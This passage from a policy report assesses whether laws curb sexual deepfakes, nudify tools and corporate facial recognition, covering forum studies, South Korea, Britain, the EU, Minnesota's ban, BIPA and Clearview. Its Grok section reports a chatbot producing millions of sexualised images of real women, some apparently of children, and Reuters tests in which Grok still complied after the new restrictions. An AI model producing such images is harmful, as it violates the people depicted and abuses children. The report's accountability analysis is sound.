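Two of the seven results show no clear change. Posts tagged as fakes on Site B rose in line with the comparison sections. Celebrity posts fell below their comparison sections, but seven other sections diverged more sharply in the placebo test, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Users may also have switched from the celebrity tag to another one for the same pictures.

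The 4chan result is the hardest to interpret. Its p-value is the lowest possible with so few sections, and the whole site was offline from April 14 to 25, just before the House vote. The requests section was below its synthetic control before the outage and rose above it afterwards, but any effect of the law is hard to separate from the forum's recovery.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mostly moved deepfakes elsewhere instead of suppressing them, much as the 2018 closures did with sex advertising. Their data fit that explanation but do not establish it, partly because the researchers did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other forums. MrDeepfakes had also recorded only 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times that number, so although posts on different sites are not strictly comparable, former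 MrDeepfakes users are unlikely to account for most of the increase.

Better AI tools could account for much of it. The synthetic control assumes that, without the two events, deepfake sections would have kept pace with ordinary pornography on the same site. If making a deepfake became much easier in the summer of 2025, the deepfake sections would have grown faster regardless of what Congress did. The placebo test cannot detect this, because the other sections did not depend on the same tools.

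Something other than the House vote or the closure of MrDeepfakes probably started the increase on Site A. Posts in its deepfake section began to rise relative to the control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have been reacting to the bill, which the Senate had passed in February, or to a British deadline of March 16 for platforms to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. When the researchers moved the start of the event back to that date, they found a similar gap of 763 posts a week, so the increase itself is robust.

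Above all, the data end on September 30, 2025, more than seven months before the removal duty took effect and before any court had convicted anyone under the Act. The study is good evidence that a new criminal offense and the loss of one big site did not reduce posting on these forums, but it cannot show whether removals, seizures and prison sentences work better.

Judging by how the forums handle removals now, a 48-hour deadline could help on Site B but will probably do little on Site A or 4chan. Site B seems generally to comply with removal requests, and it lists more than 700 people and companies whose material it will not host. Site A does not appear to honour any removal requests, and its domain and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan explains how to send a request under the Act, but its posts usually disappear within days anyway, often after others have saved the images.

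Surveys could measure the harm more directly than counts of posts. In autumn 2024 Thorn, a US charity that fights child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and about 6% said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. Asking the same question now would at least show whether that share has risen or fallen, though a national survey would have no comparison group.

### South Korea's arrests

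South Korea passed a broader law in September 2024, after journalists and students exposed Telegram groups trading sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and soldiers. The law, which took effect on October 16, raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing a sexual deepfake from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker intended to distribute it. Buying, keeping or watching a sexual deepfake can bring up to three years in prison.

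Police received 156 reports of these crimes in 2021 and 160 in 2022. Figures from the National Police Agency then show a steep rise:

| Period | Reports | Suspects caught | Teenagers among the suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 120 | 91 (76%) |
| 2024 | 1,202 | 682 | 548 (80%) |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | About 1,450 | 895 (62%) |

The last two rows overlap by two months, so they should not be added together.

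Most of the 2024 increase came before the law took effect, so it does not mean that the law backfired. Police had already received 964 of the year's 1,202 reports by the end of October, only two weeks after the law began to apply. The scandal also encouraged victims to come forward. If 5% of victims reported in 2023, there were 3,600 incidents that year. The same number of incidents in 2024 would have produced 1,202 reports if a third of victims had reported. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but the scandal was so prominent that a big change is plausible.

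The number of arrests also depends on what the police do. The new law gave them more offences to investigate, and in October 2024 Telegram began to answer their requests for user data, which it had long ignored. Since June 2025 officers have also been able to work undercover in cases with adult victims. A higher chance of being caught should deter some offenders in time, but in the short run it raises the number of arrests. If police lost interest, arrests could fall even if offending did not.

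The ages of the suspects limit what longer sentences can achieve. In 2024, 104 of the 682 suspects were under 14, too young for criminal punishment in South Korea. Many older teenagers probably knew little about the penalties. The number of teenage suspects rose in the following period, but their share of all suspects fell, perhaps because schools had warned pupils or because police were now catching adults who had bought or watched the images.

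South Korea comes much closer than the United States to making arrest a real risk. Its police caught around 1,450 suspects in a year, while the United States, with more than six times the population, had three known federal defendants under the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the law's first 14 months. If punishment alone can control sexual deepfakes, the effect should appear first in South Korea. Repeated anonymous surveys of pupils would be the best way to detect it.

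### Britain's offences and image matching

Britain punishes individuals more broadly than the United States does and requires more of platforms. Since January 31, 2024, it has been an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate image, including a deepfake, without consent. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the sharer wanted to cause distress. In February 2026 it also became an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one.

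The British rule on requests would cover much of what Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found on 4chan, where the person asking for the image may never publish anything. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would usually apply only to the user who made the image and posted it in reply. But the British rule would be hard to enforce, since 4chan's users are anonymous and many live abroad.

Britain is moving from having platforms remove images after a complaint to having them detect images at upload. In June 2025 its communications regulator proposed that some services compare new images with a database of hashes from known intimate image abuse. The main such database, StopNCII, lets victims create the hash on their own phones, so the picture never leaves the device. Every participating service could then block matching images, whereas a victim using the American system has to find each platform and send it a request.

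In September 2026 the regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It is too soon to know the results of these measures. Hash matching will probably work best against the repeated posting of one image, which is a large part of the harm to victims. But it cannot recognise a deepfake that nobody has reported, and a nudify tool can make a new one from the same photograph in less than a minute.

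## Sexual deepfakes: laws against the tools that make them

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to the people who make or share them, but some newer laws apply to the companies that supply nudify tools. It is too early to tell whether these newer laws reduce the harm. A federal appeals court paused Minnesota's ban two months after it took effect, and the EU's ban began only on December 2, 2026. The best evidence that legal pressure can change a tool comes from January 2026, when X restricted its chatbot Grok after several governments threatened to use existing laws.

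### How the trade works

A customer of a nudify site uploads a photograph of someone, gets a few free images and then pays for more, sometimes as little as $1 each. The sites depend on well-known companies for most of what they need to operate. Santiago Lakatos, an investigative researcher, reviewed 85 of these sites in July 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to host or deliver 62 of them, and customers could sign in to 53 with a Google account.

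A larger survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), examined 181 sites and found that about three quarters depended on Cloudflare or Vercel, another hosting company. These suppliers may not know what the sites sell. If both companies refused to serve the sites, many would go offline at once, but the operators could quickly move to other suppliers.

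Payments are harder to trace. Dozens of sites mentioned Square, Stripe or PayPal, though the researchers did not check whether the sites could take money through them. When they looked more closely at 28 busy sites, they found that what looked like card payments went through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the sellers. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site recruited people to collect payments through their personal Venmo and Cash App accounts.

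Another site claimed to have paid people who referred customers $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million.

There are fewer sellers than sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified at least 12 groups of sites in which each group appeared to share an operator. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law. If a court closes one web address, the same operator's other sites may keep running.

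#### Advertisements and app stores

Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta prohibits such advertisements. Removing the advertisements would help, but display advertising and social media together accounted for only about 6% of visits to the ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey. About half of visits were direct, a quarter came from search engines and 16% came from links on other sites. Some direct visitors may have first learned of a site from an advertisement, so the 6% probably understates advertising's influence.

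App stores have made more progress. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could digitally undress people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found such apps easily in March, but the same searches returned none in June. Both companies already had rules against these apps, so publicity may have mattered as much as the new laws. The searches would miss ordinary photo editors that can do the same thing.

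### What the traffic figures show

Three studies have estimated the trade's monthly audience. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, made the earliest of the three estimates.

| Study | Sites or providers | Monthly visitors | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | 24 million | About 710,000 |
| Indicator, 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | About 220,000 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | About 220,000 |

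The larger total in the 2026 survey could come entirely from counting more sites, though some of those sites may be new. The survey included face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards, and its average per site was about the same as Indicator's. The totals therefore don't show that the trade doubled between 2025 and 2026. Adding up visitors also counts a person once for each site they use.

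A repeated count of the same sites is more useful. Ten leading sites that Indicator tracks received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law during that period, but it does not ban nudify tools, so it gave little reason to expect their traffic to fall. No similar count covers the period since the newer bans began.

### Lawsuits against operators

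San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024, mainly under California's unfair competition law. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, Chiu's office said ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites.

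Ten of 16 is a better result than most laws in this field have produced, but a site that blocks Californians may still serve everyone else. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many sites returned under new names. Customers also had plenty of other sites to choose from. The 16 sites averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, while the ten busiest in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey averaged about 54 million in the winter of 2025–26.

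In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline, a Hong Kong company, to stop it from advertising its CrushAI apps on Facebook and Instagram. The lawsuit did not seek to close the apps. Advertising for nudify tools continued on both platforms. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools that had run there since September 10.

Britain has tried using its age-check rules against nudify sites. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran one, £50,000 for not checking visitors' ages. The fine did not make other operators comply. On April 1, 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 163 nudify sites it could reach from Britain. Only two had measures to verify that users were adults, and another 61 just asked visitors to click a button saying they were 18 or over.

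### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures on the platform with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result where she and everyone else could see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited this estimate in defence of the state's ban in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

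The group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had made. Its estimate for children is extrapolated from only about 100 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million images include pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so many were not nudes and some were probably legal. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

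Governments and X then acted in quick succession:

- **January 7:** Grok was still making sexualised images of famous women and minors, although Musk already faced possible legal consequences, according to Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*.
- **January 9:** X limited image requests to paying users.
- **January 10 and 11:** Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok. The Philippines followed a few days later.
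- **January 12:** Ofcom opened an investigation into X.
- **January 14:** X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day.
- **January 26:** The European Commission opened its own investigation.

All three countries that had blocked Grok restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

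#### Whether the restrictions held

The restrictions seem to have worked better on X's public pages than in private use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Grok appeared to have stopped producing the images users requested in public. The institute counted more than 428,000 posts between November and April 1 in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from late December to January 11. The monthly count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

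Reuters reporters tested Grok privately with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. After the new restrictions, it still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month. The tests were small, so the drop could be due to chance.

#### Legal threat or bad publicity

The effect of legal threats is hard to separate from that of publicity, because news coverage helped prompt the threats. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample contained 3,307 news items and posts about sexual deepfakes in December and 18,510 in January. The coverage may also have encouraged more people to try the feature. Public requests were already falling when X announced its strictest limits, so those limits cannot explain the whole decline. The decline may have started because X restricted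 the feature to paying users or because the novelty faded.

The best sign that law mattered is X's January 14 announcement that it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. A company worried only about its reputation would have had less reason to vary the rule by country. Researchers could test the laws' effect by sending Grok the same requests from countries with and without them, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

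### The British and European investigations

Nearly 11 months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not announced a decision. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on October 14, says Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include protecting users from intimate image abuse. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

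During the investigation, Ofcom found that people using some X accounts could see pornography without proving they were adults, and X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it. The flaw had no direct connection with Grok, but the fix shows that an investigation can change a platform's conduct before any fine.

The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act was still open after ten months. This EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three yearly risk reports, but none assessed Grok (Suzanne Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). In one, X rated the spread of child abuse imagery as a "low risk item".

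Ten months is not unusually long under this law. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and took until December 3, 2026, to reach preliminary findings on fraudulent advertisements, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, a preliminary finding on Grok would come in September 2028. The delay matters less if X's safeguards now work, but outsiders have little recent evidence that they do.

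Private lawsuits may put more financial pressure on xAI. Families in Arkansas have sued over sexual images of their daughters, and a British lawmaker has sued over fake images of herself. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than $500 million for possible losses from these and other claims, according to a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

### The EU and British bans

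The EU added its ban to the AI Act through the same amending law that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The ban covers supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). A separate clause covers child abuse imagery. Breaking either rule carries the Act's highest fines.

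The ban also applies to general tools such as Grok. Companies may not sell AI systems in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against making such material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). What counts as adequate is not yet settled. The Commission published draft guidelines only when the ban began and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

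Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too short to judge the ban, but researchers can use the count as a baseline. Enforcement against small foreign sites will fall mostly to national authorities, which many governments were late to name. The Commission has also demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep nudify apps off their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

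Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. That criticism is fair in Grok's case, but the Act's risk duties cover only very large platforms, so they would not apply to most dedicated nudify sites.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026. It criminalizes providing nudify tools and requires intimate images to be removed within 48 hours of a report. These provisions may take effect later, since ministers often set later start dates for parts of an Act. When ministers announced the ban in January, they said it targeted apps made solely to undress people, which would exclude a general chatbot like Grok. No prosecution for supplying a nudify tool appears to have become public by early December.

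### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota was the first US state to ban nudification technology outright, although Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudify services (MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*). Legislators approved the ban by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on August 1, 2026.

The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F. No. 1606* bars companies from "nudifying" pictures of identifiable people or letting users do so. Nudifying means adding a realistic intimate body part that the original did not show. The law also bans advertising such services. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, which probably protects traditional photo editing software.

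Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, as well as punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. At $1 an image, a site would lose money if the state collected the full $500,000 on more than one use in 500,000. But the state would have trouble collecting anything from an anonymous operator in Belize, so the penalty threatens large American companies far more than most dedicated nudify sites.

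#### The free speech dispute

xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricts far more speech than the First Amendment allows. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agreed while condemning both Grok and nudify apps. He compared the ban with Minnesota's older law against sharing real intimate images, which the state's highest court upheld in 2020. That law applies only to people who intentionally share an image without consent, and it exempts medicine, journalism, education and some commercial uses.

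The new ban has none of these limits. It makes no exception for an adult who consents or who edits a picture of themselves. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts also includes the inner thigh, so an edit that puts a clothed man in swimming shorts could arguably be illegal.

The ban also doesn't require the company to know what a user did. If a chatbot's filter missed only 20 unlawful edits among a million requests, the company could owe up to $10 million. A court could impose less, but the company can't count on that, so it might block many lawful pictures to be safe. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the case may settle what an AI company must know before a state can hold it liable.

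Minnesota's defence starts from the scale of the harm, which xAI does not dispute. xAI says that Grok already has "rigorous protections" against making these images. If these work, the ban should have little effect on the company. The state could also argue that a consent exception would be easy to abuse, because a website cannot tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph agreed. But California lost its election deepfake case partly because it had narrower options, and Minnesota could face the same objection because it could, for example, require companies to take reasonable precautions instead of penalising every failure.

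#### The case so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, which suggested that it did not face urgent harm. He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). By then, the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

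On October 2 the federal appeals court put the law on hold while it considers xAI's appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so we can infer little from it about how the judges view the free speech claim. The court was still reviewing the appeal in November.

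xAI had originally asked the lower court to stop enforcement only against itself, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* of July records. Depending on how far the appeals court's order extends, Minnesota may still be able to act against other companies. No penalty under the law appears to have become public during the two months before the pause.

### Tools that run on a user's own computer

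Bans on companies have less effect when nobody is selling a service, because hosting companies, card processors and app stores cannot stop someone who already has the software. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes users on 4chan who follow written guides, download free AI models and make sexual deepfakes on their own computers. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to reproduce real people's likenesses. Some methods need only a handful of photographs.

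The EU's AI Act mostly exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it would do little against these users. Britain's offence of creating a sexual deepfake does apply to them, but police would first have to learn that the image exists.

Installing a model takes more effort than uploading a picture to a website, so a ban on the easy tools could still protect many people, especially from classmates who would not make that effort. Researchers could test this by adding a question about tools to surveys of pupils.

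## Facial recognition by companies: consent laws and Clearview AI

A 2008 Illinois consent law has probably changed how companies use facial recognition more than any other US law. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it and later deleted more than a billion faceprints worldwide. Several companies don't offer face-matching features in Illinois. Consent laws have worked much less well against Clearview AI. Courts and regulators have restricted who can use its search engine, but its database has grown from about 3 billion images to more than 60 billion.

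### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the face or hand. Before collecting any of these, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. The person must then agree in writing or by electronic signature. The company may not sell the data, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Photographs are exempt, but courts have generally let people sue over faceprints made from them.

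Legislators reasoned that people can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. They exempted government agencies, contractors working for state or local government, and many financial institutions, so the act does not directly restrict police searches.

A person whose data a company collected unlawfully can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. If they lost more than that, they can claim the actual loss instead. If they win, the company also has to pay their reasonable legal fees.

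Few people used this right in the act's first decade. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the theme park company Six Flags, which had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass. The court held that people can sue over a violation without showing that it caused further injury. Lawyers have since filed well over a thousand cases.

### Damages per scan or per person

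Until 2024, a company's liability depended heavily on what counted as one violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had required staff to scan a finger to see their pay records, and in 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that each scan gave rise to a new claim.

Suppose an employer has 100 workers who each scan a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, and none has signed a release. Each worker makes 500 scans a year, and together they make 50,000.

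| Type of violation | Maximum damages per scan | Maximum damages per person |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent, $1,000 | $50 million | $100,000 |
| Reckless or intentional, $5,000 | $250 million | $500,000 |

White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, according to Insurance Journal (2023). That is about $1.8 million each. The court replied that judges may award less than the maximum and asked legislators to reconsider the rule. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 a worker.

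Legislators changed the law that August so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation with one payment. A worker whose employer also passed the fingerprint to a payroll company without consent could still claim separately for that disclosure. Lawyers hurried to file under the old rule, and Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) describes a surge of lawsuits between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature.

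On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the new limit to cases that were already pending. One of the three plaintiffs, a truck driver named Reginald Clay, said the railway company Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million, as Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026) calculated. Under the new limit, he can claim a single payment of $5,000 for unlawful collection. The court reasoned that the amendment changed the remedy but not the conduct the law forbids, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

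State courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, and the law firm Thompson Coburn noted after the ruling that Illinois appeals courts had not yet addressed the question. Experts still expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). As of October 2026, Clay's lawsuit was continuing and could become a class action for thousands of drivers (Bilyk, *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*, 2026).

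### The dispute over timeclocks and lawyers' fees

Critics say the act enriches lawyers and punishes employers who harmed nobody. Most of the lawsuits concern fingerprints, often scanned by staff time clocks, and few plaintiffs allege that anyone stole or misused the data. In the first case to reach a jury, in 2022, the railway company BNSF faced damages of $228 million for scanning 45,600 drivers' fingers at its gates. The judge later threw out the damages, and the company settled for $75 million. One critic told Insurance Journal that the act continued to "decimate and impair" businesses in Illinois. Liljestrand, of the law firm Lewis Brisbois, which defends companies, welcomed the Clay ruling for ending "annihilative" claims.

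The critics were right about damages per scan. A $7.5 million claim for scanning one worker's fingerprints is far out of proportion to the harm, and a small firm facing such a claim might settle even if it had a good defence. The amendment removed most of that problem.

Their case against the rest of the act is weaker. An employer can comply at little expense by having each worker sign one form, and can make signing a condition of the job, so workers may have little real choice. The danger of theft is also real. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which cannot be replaced, from its personnel office.

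In the Facebook case, lawyers received $97.5 million and each claimant about $400, which makes the legal fees harder to justify by the amount claimants received. But hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $400, so without class actions most violations would have no consequence unless a state official chose to sue.

### Facebook's faceprints

From 2010, Facebook compared faces in newly uploaded photographs with faceprints of its users and suggested whom to tag. Three Illinois users sued in 2015 because the company had not obtained their written consent. In January 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $550 million. The judge, James Donato, questioned whether that was enough, and the company raised its offer to $650 million. He approved the settlement in February 2021.

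About 6.9 million people were eligible, so the minimum damages at trial could have been $6.9 billion, more than ten times the settlement. Facebook also agreed to turn off face recognition and delete the faceprints of eligible users unless they gave consent.

On November 2, 2021, the company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down face tagging everywhere and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. Jerome Pesenti, its head of AI, cited growing public concern and wrote that regulators were still working out clear rules. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to the feature. Blind users lost automatic photo descriptions that named their friends.

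The Illinois act probably contributed to the worldwide shutdown, but nobody outside Meta can say how much. The settlement covered only Illinois, so Meta could have obeyed it and continued elsewhere. Meta also faced other strong pressures in 2021. A 2019 FTC order had restricted new uses of face recognition, and a former employee, Frances Haugen, had just released internal documents that damaged the company's reputation. Still, the Illinois case had shown how expensive the feature could be if other states passed similar laws.

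Meta kept the software behind the feature and did not promise to avoid face recognition in the future. In October 2024 it began testing face matching to detect fraudulent ads that used celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. It extended these tools to Britain and the EU in 2025. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning face recognition for its smart glasses. This would let wearers identify people they meet, which could affect strangers who had never used Facebook.

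### Features that companies withhold from Illinois

The clearest evidence that the act changes conduct comes from products that companies sell in other states but limit in Illinois:

- In 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app matched users' selfies with faces in famous paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas.
- Google's Nest cameras can recognise familiar visitors in most of the United States, but not in Illinois.
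- Amazon's Ring doorbells gained a similar feature in December 2025. Amazon left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, which bans face recognition by businesses in places open to the public.
- Meta's 2024 test of face matching against fraud initially excluded Illinois and Texas.

Attributing an effect to a law requires comparing places with and without it, and these cases come close to that comparison. The company and the product are the same inside and outside Illinois, and it is hard to think of a reason other than the law for treating the state differently. The size of the effect is less clear, because no company publishes how many faceprints it would have made in Illinois without the law.

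The act has mostly worked by keeping these features out, not by getting companies to ask for consent. A company that sells doorbell cameras, for example, cannot collect a signature from everyone who walks up to one. Companies can also be too cautious. In 2022 Meta temporarily turned off some photo and video effects in Illinois and Texas, such as masks that follow a user's face, although Meta said the effects did not identify anyone.

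Some companies have paid settlements and kept using facial recognition. Google settled a lawsuit over face grouping in Google Photos for $100 million in 2022 and still offers the feature in Illinois.

Recent rulings may push companies to keep faceprints on users' own devices. Samsung won in August 2026 because users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data (Law360, *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). Apple failed to end a suit over its Photos app, which turns each face into a list of 128 numbers. On September 30, a judge held that faceprints in Apple's cloud count as Apple's even when they are encrypted, but also broke up one of the three groups of plaintiffs (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*).

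Before that ruling, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) put Apple's possible liability at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, about half the population of Illinois. The Facebook settlement suggests that any actual payment would be far smaller, but per-person damages still give a large company a strong reason to obey the law.

### The Texas settlements

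Texas passed a similar consent law in 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Attorney General Ken Paxton brought the first suit under the law in February 2022, against Meta over face tagging. By then, Facebook users in Illinois had been in court for nearly seven years.

The Texas cases produced more money. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years, and Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion. Google's payment also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it is unclear how much of it was for faceprints and voiceprints. The money went to the state, not directly to the people whose faces the companies had scanned.

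Neither settlement is good evidence that the Texas law stopped the disputed conduct. Meta had announced the shutdown of its facial recognition system three months before Texas sued, and Google said it had already changed the policies and did not have to alter its products. The effect on later decisions is easier to see. Three months after agreeing to pay Texas $1.4 billion, Meta left the state out of its test of face matching.

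### Clearview AI's customers and its database

In early 2020, Clearview AI's users included shops, banks and private individuals as well as police. That May, facing lawsuits under the Illinois act, Clearview told a federal court that it was closing every account not linked to a government body and every account in Illinois. It was trying to avoid an injunction, so the lawsuits almost certainly caused or at least hastened the change.

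The ACLU settled a separate case against Clearview in Illinois state court in May 2022. The settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database. It also barred access for Illinois state and local agencies, including police, until 2027. Illinois residents could ask the company to block their faces from search results. But Clearview could continue collecting photographs and selling searches to federal agencies and to police in other states.

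Class actions against Clearview sought money for people across the country. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers accepted a 23% stake in the company, which a judge approved in March 2025. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* cites an estimate of $51.75 million for that stake, which implies that the company was worth $225 million. People in the class would get more if Clearview prospered, and Public Citizen objected that this made them endorse the activity they had sued over. A coalition of states complained that the deal did nothing to stop Clearview from using people's faces, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit overturned the approval because residents of a few states would get far more than everyone else. As Public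 Citizen explains, nobody in the negotiations had represented the people who belonged only to the nationwide class. Writing for the court, Hamilton (2026) found nothing inherently wrong with payment in shares or with the lack of an order to stop using people's faces. The case has gone back to the lower court, which could approve a revised deal that still leaves the database intact.

Clearview's database has grown throughout these cases. It had more than 3 billion images in May 2021, according to *European privacy activists launch international assault on Clearview AI's facial recognition service* (Meyer, 2021). The company's website gave a figure of more than 50 billion in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and by October 2025 the company was claiming more than 60 billion (*Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, Reuters, 2025). These figures count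 images, not people, and they come from the company, which has a commercial reason to quote high numbers, but a twentyfold increase leaves little doubt that the database grew.

The searches may also become more intrusive. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview had been testing a tool that can add a person's possible addresses, employers and associates to a face match.

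Members of the public can still run face searches, even though Clearview is barred from selling to them. PimEyes, a search engine run from outside the United States, lets paying customers look for other pictures of a face online. In 2024 two Harvard students connected it to a pair of smart glasses and identified strangers on the street.

### European fines that Clearview has not paid

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits much of what Clearview does, because the company has no consent or other legal basis for making faceprints of people in Europe. Regulators in four EU countries have fined it and ordered it to delete their residents' data.

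| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

These penalties total €95.7 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that Clearview had paid none of its EU fines, as reported in Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*. Clearview did not contest the Dutch decision, so it can no longer appeal, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024).

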